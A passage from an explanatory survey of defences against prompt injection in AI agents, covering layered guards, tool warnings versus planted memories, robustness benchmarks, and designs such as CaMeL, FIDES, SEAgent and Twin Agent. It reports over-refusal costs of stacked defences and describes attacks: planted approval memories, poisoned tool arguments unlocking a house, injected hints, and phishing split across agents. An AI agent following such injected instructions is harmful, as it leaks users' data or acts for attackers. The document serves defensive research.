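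Without any defence, the search succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model alone reduced this to 3%, and the voting method to 65%. None of the other five made a measurable difference. The text filter had stopped every prompt from an older style of attack that appends gibberish to the request, but it stopped none of the fluent prompts. One of the probes was good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in ordinary use, but it also stopped none of the fluent prompts, because the search had moved the probe's score into the harmless range.

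All seven layers together let through 2% of attacks, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 3% for the guard model alone. Without the guard model, the other six let through 57%, better than the 65% for the best of them alone but worse than the 47% that Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from separate tests of each layer. They also tested four pairs of layers, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone.

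The loss of usefulness was easier to detect. The undefended model refused 8% of harmless requests. The guard model raised this to 26%, and the full stack raised it to 83%, compared with the 60% predicted from testing the layers separately. Some layers changed the model's input or output in ways that caused refusals no single layer produced. A deployer who tested the layers separately would have overestimated both security and usefulness.

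The layers tended to fail together because they protected the same model. The experiment gave no evidence that similarities between their mechanisms were to blame. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same search three times against the undefended model, and the runs succeeded on much the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62 between runs. No pair of defences had a measurably higher correlation. Most of the correlation came from the requests themselves, since the model gave some kinds of harmful answer far more readily than others.

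The guard model provided nearly all of the protection, but it was less reliable than it first appeared. It let through 19% of attacks of a second kind, in which an attacking model rewrites its own prompts, even though that method had only a thirtieth of the search budget. A stack that depends on one strong layer is therefore exposed to whatever that layer misses.

### Layers that share one context

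Some layers of defence for agents consist only of text in the model's context, such as a warning in a tool's description. *Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026) tested how effective such warnings are against competing text. Han gave agents a malicious tool that was presented as a way to check the computer's status but sent private files to an attacker. The user then made an ordinary request for a status check. The main experiment ran every combination of three agents (Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and Claude Code), three models and five conditions 20 times, for a total of 900 runs.

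Han also recorded where each attack stopped. The model could refuse to call the tool, the call could go ahead without leaking anything, the agent's own mechanisms could intercept it, or the data could reach the attacker. A single attack success rate would merge the first three outcomes and so wouldn't show which layer worked.

| Text in the model's context | Runs in which the model did not refuse |
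|---|---|
| No warning | 90.6% |
| A warning to inspect the tool's code before use | 9.4% |
| A planted memory that the user had approved the tool | 100% |
| The warning and the planted memory | 61.7% |
| The warning, the planted memory and a note that memories are unverified | 4.4% |

The warning worked well until the attacker's text contradicted it. Both were passages in the same context, and which one prevailed depended heavily on the model. With both the warning and the false memory present, GLM-5.3 failed to refuse in 16.7% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 90%. Han advises builders, "do not add components arithmetically".

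No agent intercepted anything in the 900 runs, and once a model had agreed to call the tool, the data nearly always reached the attacker. Han cautions that this result applies to the test set-up and doesn't show that the products lack such defences. The warning's wording also mattered. A placeholder of equal length had almost no effect, and a warning to check only where the tool came from left the failure rate at 86.7%.

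In another experiment, the malicious tool was the only way to complete the user's task. The warning reduced leaks to the attacker from 100% to 1.7%, but in 76.1% of runs the agent exposed sensitive information locally, such as in its reply or a file. Han did not test adaptive attackers or measure how the warnings combine with permissions and sandboxes, the combination that would matter most in practice.

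### The case that robust models are enough

The opposing view is that these results describe weak or outdated models, and that a sufficiently robust model with a good monitor makes elaborate restrictions unnecessary. The evidence for this view has quickly become much stronger. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 63% of the time within 100 attempts on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. By July 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, compared with 16.5% for the best rival from another company. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust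 model yet on the external benchmark for indirect injection.

Other developers have since caught up. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks for two of Google's Gemini 4 models, and slightly higher rates for Anthropic's models. Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a rate of 94.3%, so the argument applies only to some models.

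These tests are also harder to dismiss than the older ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. It draws its attacks from public competitions, and human competitors were the strongest attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and British and American government institutes helped write the report on a large public competition in indirect injection (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

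Training has changed too. Nasr and colleagues argued that trained defences failed because they were trained against a fixed set of attacks. They noted that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when developers generated new attacks during training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker, trained through self-play, that the company uses to make its models more robust. OpenAI says its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment, and PYMNTS reported an attack success rate of 1%.

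A robust model protects on every route where it chooses the action, including routes that the author of a permission rule forgot. It also avoids much of the lost work that restrictions cause. But Nasr and colleagues add that robustness gained in training covers the kinds of attack used in training. Attacks collected in earlier competitions cannot have been designed against a model released later. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 also came after the strong results.

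### Whether a low rate is low enough

Published rates are hard to apply to a deployment because they depend on the number of attempts. The last column below shows what the rate for one attempt would imply if attempts were independent.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
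| Opus 4.8, indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3.0% |

Repeated attempts succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt were independent, which suggests that some scenarios fail within a few attempts while others resist nearly all of them. The average success rate would then overstate the risk to a deployment that resembles the resistant scenarios and understate it for one that resembles the others.

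An attacker can also spread attempts over many victims. If someone emailed the same kind of injection to 50,000 assistants and the 0.2% rate still applied, about 100 would comply. One user might reasonably accept that risk, but the company that runs all 50,000 could not. The acceptable rate also depends on what a successful attack can do. A 2% rate may be tolerable for an assistant that can only add calendar entries, but it isn't for an agent that can transfer a company's money.

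To keep the chance of any successful attack below t over n independent attempts, a builder must keep the success rate per attempt below roughly t/n. If an agent will face 1,000 attacks a year and the builder tolerates a 1% chance that at least one succeeds, the rate must be below about 1 in 100,000. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent trials with no successes. By the same calculation, a test of 129 scenarios with no successes is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3% in scenarios of the same kind, but it sets no limit on the rate in other kinds.

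*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* responds to the case for robust models by arguing that a robust model reduces the burden on the other defences, but that security should not rest on it alone. The paper's alternative is also defence in depth, but it adds sandboxes and data-flow controls, which work differently from the model.

### What makes layers independent

Two layers of defence are less likely to fail together if they receive different information. In Han's study, the warning and the planted memory reached the same model through the same context, so the attacker's text could cancel the defender's. The classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode avoids this problem because it never receives tool results, but this means it must assess a command without knowing what the agent has downloaded.

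The layers should also use different mechanisms. Persuasive wording that gets past one language model may also get past a second, but it has no effect on a list of permitted network addresses. A different mechanism doesn't guarantee that a layer will help, though. The odd-character statistic in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack was the only layer that involved no model, and it blocked none of the prompts in their main comparison. One way to detect an ineffective layer is to run the same attacks with no defence and check whether the layer changes any result.

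Layers also need separate privileges. If an agent can edit its filter's settings, stop its monitor and delete its log, an attacker who controls the agent controls all three. Running the monitor under another account, on a machine the agent cannot reach, removes this shared point of failure. Designs that divide privileges within the agent apply the same principle to the model's tools and data.

Even if layers differ in all these respects, their failure rates do not simply multiply against an attacker who knows about them. Suppose a model follows 2% of injected instructions, and a network rule blocks every destination except a few trusted services. If only a tenth of attackers' goals were achievable through those services, multiplying would give a combined success rate of 0.2%. But an informed attacker would pursue only those goals and still succeed 2% of the time. The rule would put the other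 nine-tenths of the goals out of reach without lowering that attacker's success rate.

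## Agent designs that limit what a misled model can do

A builder who expects the model to sometimes follow injected instructions can design the system to limit the harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) proposes that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning one with negative side effects on the system or its environment. This rule also covers the agent's output, since a reply can leak data through a link or contain text that later misleads an agent.

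An agent that follows the rule can't do some tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while both the agent and its defences depend on current language models. They instead ask which useful agents a developer could secure today, and offer six design patterns for building them.

### Six design patterns

In the action-selector pattern, the model matches a request to an action on the developer's list and never receives the result. For example, a customer service chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the password settings. Text in the results cannot influence the model, but the chatbot cannot do anything that depends on those results or isn't on the list.

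A plan-then-execute agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A planted calendar entry cannot add a third call, although it can change the email's contents. The agent also cannot revise its plan when it finds something unexpected.

The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model that has no dangerous tools and returns a restricted answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. A second step collects the invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the agent treats the other files. The pattern suits work that splits into independent pieces, but the second step lacks any information that the restricted answers leave out.

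The dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answers in named variables and inserts their contents when a tool runs. The privileged model can pass an answer to a tool without seeing it, but it cannot use the answer's contents to choose its next step.

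In the code-then-execute design, the model writes a program that calls tools and sends untrusted text to models that cannot call tools. A program can express more than a list of tool calls, but text planted by an attacker can still corrupt the values that pass through the program.

Context minimisation defends against a hostile user, or hostile text a user has pasted. For example, a car dealer's chatbot can turn the customer's request into a database query and delete the request from its context before writing a reply, so a planted demand for a huge discount does not affect the quote. The chatbot also loses any legitimate details that the query left out.

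Beurer-Kellner and colleagues match these patterns to ten applications. An email and calendar assistant could use a fixed plan, the dual LLM pattern or a generated program. They list only the dual LLM pattern for a software engineering agent, whose next step usually depends on what it has just read.

### Rules for combining capabilities

A simpler test is based only on what an agent can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could control, and the ability to communicate externally in ways that could leak data. The assistant that looks up the plumber's visit has all three. It would lose the third if it could only draft messages for the user to send and had no other way to communicate externally.

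Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from a similar assistant called Email-Bot. Under the rule, as reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. The properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes state changes that send no data off the machine, such as deleting a file.

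Both rules are easy to apply to a list of tools, but both are coarse. Meta's diagram labels any pair of properties "safe", though the rule is meant only to prevent the most serious consequences. An agent that reads strangers' web pages and can post in its user's name could publish something damaging without any private data. The rule also applies only within a single session, which leaves a gap if the agent has a memory. The agent could save a planted instruction in one session and act on it in a later one that contains private data but no new untrusted input. To apply the rule properly, a builder would have to count saved notes as untrusted input.

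### CaMeL and one request

The email assistant needs all three properties to be useful, so its builder has to control how data moves between them. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others published in 2025, does this with the code-then-execute pattern. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe its parts: a privileged model, a quarantined model, and an execution layer that records the origin of each value and checks a policy before each tool call. Suppose the user writes "send Bob the file he asked for":

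1. The privileged model receives the request and writes a short program. The program fetches Bob's latest message, has the quarantined model extract the name of the file he wants, opens that file, and emails it to the address for Bob in the user's contacts.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the first line. Bob's message becomes a stored value that the privileged model never reads.
3. The quarantined model reads the message and returns a file name in the form the program requires. It has no tools.
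4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value of where it came from and who may read it. The file name came from Bob's message, and the address came from the contacts.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter compares these records with the policy for the email tool.

CaMeL calls the records "capabilities", but they describe data and don't grant access. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word for tickets that grant access.

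Now suppose an attacker has managed to put text into Bob's message.

| What the planted text attempts | Effect of the fixed plan | Effect of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent delete the calendar | Blocks it, because the program contains no such call | None needed |
| Replace the file name with that of the user's tax return | None | Block it if the policy requires Bob to be a permitted reader of the file |
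| Supply a new address for Bob | Blocks it here, but not if the program takes the address from the message | Block it if the policy requires a trusted recipient |
| Name a different file that Bob may read | None | None under either policy |

The second and third rows are poisoned arguments, in which the agent makes the call the user wanted but with a value the attacker chose. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates one against CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door and said her ID was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access, but text planted in the message substituted another ID, and the attacker got access to the house.

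Ji and colleagues do not say which policy governed the door tool. Tallam and Miller describe a CaMeL default that refuses any call whose arguments derive from untrusted data. That default would have stopped the attack, but it would also have refused the owner's honest request, because the daughter's ID was only in the message. Bob's file raises the same difficulty. When a user asks an agent to act on a value from an untrusted source, labels can show where the value came from, but someone still has to decide whether the value is correct.

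### Labels and how they spread

CaMeL's labels are one form of information flow control. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses an integrity label, which marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

Anything new the agent produces gets the most restrictive combination of its sources' labels. If z derives from x and y, its label is ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), where ⊔ is called the join. Joining a trusted label with an untrusted one gives an untrusted label. For confidentiality, the join keeps only the readers allowed by both sources. If Ana, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dana may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

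Two policies then cover most tool calls. One permits a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it, and the other permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it. A builder can require both or accept either. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) accepts either for tools that send data out, on the reasoning that a user who asks for a message in a trusted context presumably means to release its contents. In the case of Bob's file, the decision to send came from the user's own request, so this rule would let the tax return go to Bob unless it also required a trusted file name.

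Labels spread quickly in an ordinary agent. The model reads its whole context at every step, and nobody can tell exactly which parts affected its output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. After the agent reads one email from a stranger, every later tool call counts as untrusted. After it reads a few confidential documents with different permitted readers, the user may be the only person allowed to see the result. This problem, called label explosion, can leave an agent secure but nearly useless. Costa and colleagues mention one remedy under development, which finds the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone, so that it inherits fewer restrictions.

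Sometimes a restriction has to be lifted. Declassification does this for confidential data, and endorsement marks untrusted data as trusted after some check. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email that lists ten jobs, each requiring a consequential action. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten after asking once instead of ten times. But if the user overlooks an eleventh instruction in the email, endorsement marks that instruction as trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues leave blanket declassification out of their design because whether to release private data depends so much on the situation. They prefer to have the user approve each message.

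### FIDES

FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, reduces label explosion by hiding data from the planning model. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the current context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Trusted fields, such as a date that the mail server generated, stay visible. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model process it, while its own context remains trusted.

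Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the planning model open a variable and read it. The context then takes on the variable's label, which limits what the agent may do next. Reading the variable allows the agent to handle requests where the right action depends on what it finds, as long as the request doesn't then require an action the label forbids.

Costa and colleagues propose a narrower exception for answers that carry little information. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one requests a meeting. The quarantined model can answer yes or no, which conveys at most one bit. A policy may let the planner act on that answer because a single bit is very unlikely to contain an injection. A second query extracts the meeting details into a variable that goes straight to the calendar tool. The attacker can still cause a false "yes" and choose the time and guests,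 but cannot make the agent do anything except create an event.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES with its policy checks switched off let through 21, because the planner sometimes opened a variable that contained an attack. With the checks on, FIDES let none through, and neither did the ordinary agent once it had label tracking and the same checks. These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues inspected and judged harmless, such as attempts the benchmark counted as successes even though the policy had blocked the call.

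This zero rate does not depend on the attacker's wording, unlike the near-zero rates that Nasr and colleagues later overturned. An automated search for better phrasing would change an email's text but not its label. The result does depend on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used, so the test confirms that the enforcement works when the labels are right. A company labelling its own data does not know in advance which fields attackers will use.

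The effect on utility varied a great deal between environments.

| Share of tasks completed without an attack, GPT-4o | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

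The second row shows the effect of label explosion, and the third shows how much of the loss hidden variables recover. Travel is an exception, because many of its tools could run in an untrusted context anyway and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a stronger reasoning model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

A better model cannot recover every task that fails under the policy. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy exists to prevent. In one banking task that succeeded, the user wanted a new password if any recent transaction looked suspicious, but the transaction descriptions were hidden as untrusted. The model judged a transaction suspicious by its amount, which was trusted, and changed the password without reading the description. This complied with the policy, but the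 agent made its decision on incomplete information.

### Mandatory access control

FIDES labels individual pieces of data, whereas Ji and colleagues' proposed system, SEAgent, labels tools, databases and agents, and applies rules to the paths between them. SEAgent is a form of mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that apply to every program and that neither the program nor its user can override.

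In SEAgent, each tool has five attributes: what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, how far to trust its output, and whether that output is personal. As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for each call, result and message. Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks any path from a tool that returns unvetted outside content to a tool that makes changes of moderate or high sensitivity. Another blocks any path from highly sensitive personal data to the email tool.

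SEAgent follows paths, so it can catch a confused deputy that spans two agents. In a test case, a web-search agent from an outside developer had no access to the front door, so it asked the smart-lock agent to open it. SEAgent detected the path from an unverified agent to a sensitive tool and refused the call.

No attack succeeded against SEAgent on the AgentDojo benchmark, while 39% succeeded against an unprotected agent. No attack succeeded against SEAgent on the InjecAgent benchmark either, while 7% to 80% succeeded against the unprotected agent, depending on the kind of attack.

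The evidence on utility is weaker, because Ji and colleagues measured it on other benchmarks. On API-Bank, a set of tool-using tasks, SEAgent was about as accurate as the unprotected agent and blocked almost no legitimate work. With its memory-management component on, SEAgent's accuracy on two-tool tasks was 50%, compared with 74% for the unprotected agent, though it was slightly more accurate on the other tasks. Ji and colleagues left the policies out of the multi-agent benchmark because a language model was simulating the tools, so the success rates there don't measure how much work the policies block.

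Rules about tools are also less precise than rules about data. If SEAgent's administrator labelled the smart home's message tool as unvetted outside content, the system would block both the attack and the owner's request to let his daughter in. The labels are static, which makes decisions predictable and easy to audit, but a tool keeps its label even when its content changes. SEAgent also conflicts with Saltzer and Schroeder's principles in two ways. It allows any action that no rule matches, and when a rule requires asking the user first, one of the available answers creates a permanent exception for that path.

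### Twin Agent

Software engineering is hard for all of these designs because an agent fixing a bug has to read the bug report, try something, see what happens and try again. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) loosens the separation for this kind of work and measures the resulting risk. An Explore Agent reads the untrusted material but cannot carry out privileged actions, while a Safe Agent acts without ever seeing that material. The only connection between them is a short hint about what the Safe Agent should do next, limited to 100 characters in the software tests.

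The Explore Agent can see everything the Safe Agent has done so far, so the hint needs to contain only the information the Safe Agent lacks. Hu and colleagues argue that a useful hint can be very short, whereas an injection that overrides a current frontier model usually has to be long. Limiting hint length should therefore block most attacks but little useful information. Hu and colleagues also add a detector that inspects each hint and a reminder to the Safe Agent that hints are untrusted.

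| Test and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two models with no hints | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

These attacks were fixed in advance, so Hu and colleagues also built an adaptive one for the software test. They used an automated search to find hints that might get the Safe Agent to delete a file or write a secret code into one. They then planted text in the bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy such a hint word for word. In single-turn tests, the Explore Agent complied every time. Over complete tasks, malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of the 232 (4.7%).

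The gap between 100% and 4.7% is good evidence for the design, since the attacker fully controlled one component and still usually failed. But the design does not guarantee protection, and Hu and colleagues do not claim that it does. They reran each of the 11 successful cases five times, saw no more successes, and attributed the original ones to the model's randomness. However, zero successes in 55 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%. If each malicious report had an independent 4.7% chance of succeeding, someone who filed 20 would have a 62% chance of at least one success.

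The attacker could also have been stronger. Hu and colleagues found it too expensive to optimise the attack over several turns. They also placed attacks only in bug reports, but the Safe Agent reads the code repository directly, so an instruction planted in a source file could reach it without passing through a hint. Longer hints raised both the number of bugs fixed and the success rate of attacks, so a builder can adjust hint length to trade one against the other. With hints of up to 100 characters, running the pair cost about twice as much as running one agent.

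### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees of CaMeL and FIDES hold only if certain parts of the system, including the user's request, are trustworthy. If the user pastes in a paragraph from a malicious website, the planner treats it as part of the request and may include the attack in its plan. Tallam and Miller propose screening requests for suspicious phrases, but Nasr and colleagues defeated similar filters.

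Both designs also depend on the tools and their descriptions being trustworthy. A malicious tool could mislabel its results or do something other than what the planner specified. The trusted computing base therefore includes the code that attaches the labels and any outside developer's tool server that the builder hasn't isolated.

Someone has to write and maintain the policies. CaMeL has a policy function for each tool, and Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to accumulate duplicated and inconsistent rules. They suggest keeping common rules in one place, written in a language designed for policies. That would make mistakes easier to find, but a mistake in a shared rule would affect every tool that uses it.

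An agent can leak data even when its policy is correct. Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking provides explicit secrecy, which rules out forbidden direct flows of data but does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. For example, if an agent fetches a public web page once for each overdue bill in a private file, the page's owner can learn the number of overdue bills by counting the visits, though no request contains any private data. Tallam and Miller describe similar leaks through error messages and timing. All of these are examples of Lampson's covert channels. A stronger property, non-interference, would exclude leaks through the agent's choices, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would in effect prevent an agent from making any publicly visible tool call after reading something secret.

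The designs also do not ensure that the agent's answers are accurate. An attacker's email can cause the quarantined model to return an empty summary, which the privileged model will pass on to the user. If the user relies on that summary to make a decision, the attacker has influenced the decision without triggering a forbidden call.

### The objection that these designs cost too much

The most common practical objection is that people will not use a secure agent that fails at half its tasks. CaMeL's results give this objection some support, but they vary widely. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security start-up, cite someone else's finding that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks. Hu and colleagues measured 30.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash after cutting retries from ten to three, and say that the original paper reported about 35%. The 67% must come from a different configuration, probably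 with a stronger model. In Hu and colleagues' test, CaMeL completed half as many tasks as the undefended agent.

Kolluri and colleagues reply that such comparisons are unfair because they count a task as failed if the secure agent would have needed a person's approval, but credit the undefended agent with every task it completes. They argue that, in practice, an agent without guarantees needs a person to approve each consequential action. They therefore count approvals and compare how many tasks each agent can finish without any.

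| AgentDojo, o3-mini | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before each consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Prudentia extends FIDES by giving the planning model the policies, so that the model can avoid opening variables it doesn't need, and by letting it ask the user to endorse data. With a newer model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

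On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browser agents, injected text diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the website. Prudentia blocked every attack, needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, apparently because the injected text no longer distracted the planner. The benchmark favoured Prudentia because its users only wanted to post a comment or vote for a post, and neither task requires the agent to act on what it reads.

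The argument about approvals is sound if the alternative is an agent that asks before every consequential action. It is weaker if the alternative is a product like Claude Code, which has replaced most approvals with a classifier. Such an agent rarely interrupts its user and loses little utility, but some attacks get through. Label checks are then worth their drawbacks mainly where a successful attack could do serious harm. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that people approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of prompts, which gives reason to doubt that people stop malicious actions, although they may answer more carefully when an agent asks less often.

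The other part of the objection is that few products use these designs. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues described OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot as relying on human confirmation for consequential actions. Claude Code's automatic mode, now the default on several plans, borrows one idea from these designs by withholding tool results from its classifier, but the model that proposes the actions still reads them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent may take, and that they must check on whose behalf it acts. This is close to the reasoning behind labels, but it is advice to customers and does not show that any product tracks labels.

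These examples cover well-known general-purpose products, which restrictions would hurt most. A company's own invoice agent, with five tools and a fixed routine, could adopt a fixed plan or an action selector without anyone outside noticing. Low adoption among general assistants is evidence that the designs are inconvenient for open-ended work, but it says little about whether they stop attacks. The loss of usefulness in Costa and colleagues' banking tests suggests that some of the inconvenience will remain however good models become, because those users were asking the agent to follow instructions in a file that an attacker could have written.

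## Experiments that change the architecture and keep the model

Researchers who propose a secure design usually compare it with an undefended agent. That comparison tests all the design's changes at once, which may include new prompts, detectors and policies as well as a new structure. CaMeL and Twin Agent, for instance, differ from an ordinary agent in several ways. A more direct test keeps the model, tasks and attacks the same and changes only how the system is divided. If the results then differ by more than chance would explain, the structure caused the difference.

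*SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, points out that a new arrangement of agents often changes who communicates with whom, what the agents remember and what authority they hold, all at once. It recommends varying one of these at a time where possible. It also warns that an attack on a group of agents may succeed for reasons unrelated to the group, which a researcher can check by removing the connection between the agents and running the attack again.

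### Thirteen arrangements of one model

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 arrangements of the same model on the same harmful requests. The attacker was the user, who made the requests openly. The systems had no filters, monitors or permission rules, and their prompts contained no safety instructions. Only the model's trained tendency to refuse could stop a request, so the experiment shows how architecture affects that one control.

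The requests came from three existing benchmarks. BrowserART supplied 100 web tasks such as phishing and fraud, OS-Harm supplied 44 desktop tasks, and RedCode-Gen supplied 160 requests for malicious code. Hagag and colleagues measured usefulness on 42 harmless web tasks, 50 desktop tasks and 50 coding tasks.

Seven of the arrangements differ in how they assign roles. The simplest is one agent with all the tools. Three others pair a single executor with an orchestrator, an agent that plans and delegates. The orchestrator gives the executor a broad plan, a detailed plan, or one action at a time, looking at each result. In the remaining three, the orchestrator divides the work among two, three or four specialists that each have only some of the tools. With four specialists on the web tasks, one clicks, one fills in forms, one scrolls and one opens pages. Another two arrangements change how the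 specialists communicate, and four change what they can remember.

Each attempt received one of four scores. The system could refuse during planning, refuse after the orchestrator had delegated the work, take some harmful actions without finishing, or complete the harmful task. These are the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on the web tasks:

| Arrangement | Refused while planning | Refused after delegation | Some harmful actions | Harmful task completed | Harmless tasks completed |
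|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75% | 1% | 14% | 10% | 92.9% |
| Executor with a broad plan | 94% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 83.3% |
| Executor with a detailed plan | 90% | 3% | 2% | 5% | 92.9% |
| Executor with one action at a time | 82% | 4% | 11% | 3% | 92.9% |
| Two specialists | 40% | 2% | 20% | 38% | 95.2% |
| Three specialists | 43% | 5% | 25% | 27% | 97.6% |
| Four specialists | 45% | 2% | 22% | 31% | 97.6% |

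Dividing the tools between two specialists nearly quadrupled the share of harmful tasks completed, from 10% to 38%. It did not make the system less useful, so a company that chose its architecture by testing ordinary tasks would have picked one of the three riskiest. With 100 requests, a result of 10% is compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 17%. The 38% is far outside that range, but the single executor's 3% is closer to it, so its apparent benefit could partly reflect luck.

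The coding tasks gave a different ranking. One agent completed 9.4% of the harmful requests. The executor that received one action at a time had the lowest rate on the web tasks, but on code it completed 25.0%, which was close to the highest rate and about the same as two specialists (25.6%). Refusals during planning fell from 84.4% with one agent to 13.8% with three specialists. Later agents partly made up for this by refusing 38.8% of requests after delegation, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

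The desktop results are weak evidence. There were only 44 harmful tasks, so the rise from 4.5% with one agent to 9.1% with four specialists is a rise from two tasks to four. GPT-4o also completed only one of the 50 harmless tasks as a single agent and none in any other arrangement, so its low rate of harm may reflect a lack of ability, as Debenedetti and colleagues found with weak models on AgentDojo.

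Language models did the scoring. Near the end, Hagag and colleagues checked a sample of the logs by hand and corrected the verdicts they disagreed with, which were 7% of those in the sample. The unchecked logs probably contain similar errors, which is another reason to disregard differences of a few points.

### How splitting a task weakens refusal

In one web task, the user asked for an email impersonating a vendor to obtain confidential project details. As a single agent, GPT-4o recognised a phishing attempt and refused. When the work was split among four specialists, the orchestrator told one to fill in the address, subject and message, and another to click "send". No agent refused, and the email went out.

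Each specialist starts with an empty context and receives only the orchestrator's latest instruction. Typing an address into a box is harmless in itself, and the specialist never receives the request that would reveal why the address is being typed. Hagag and colleagues conclude that no agent takes responsibility for judging the whole task.

This explains the specialists' behaviour better than the orchestrator's. The orchestrator receives the user's full request, just as a single agent does, yet it refused 82% to 94% of requests when it worked with one executor and 40% to 45% with specialists. Part of the reason may be that its instructions told it to choose a specialist and write a specific order. Hagag and colleagues changed these instructions along with the division of tools, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

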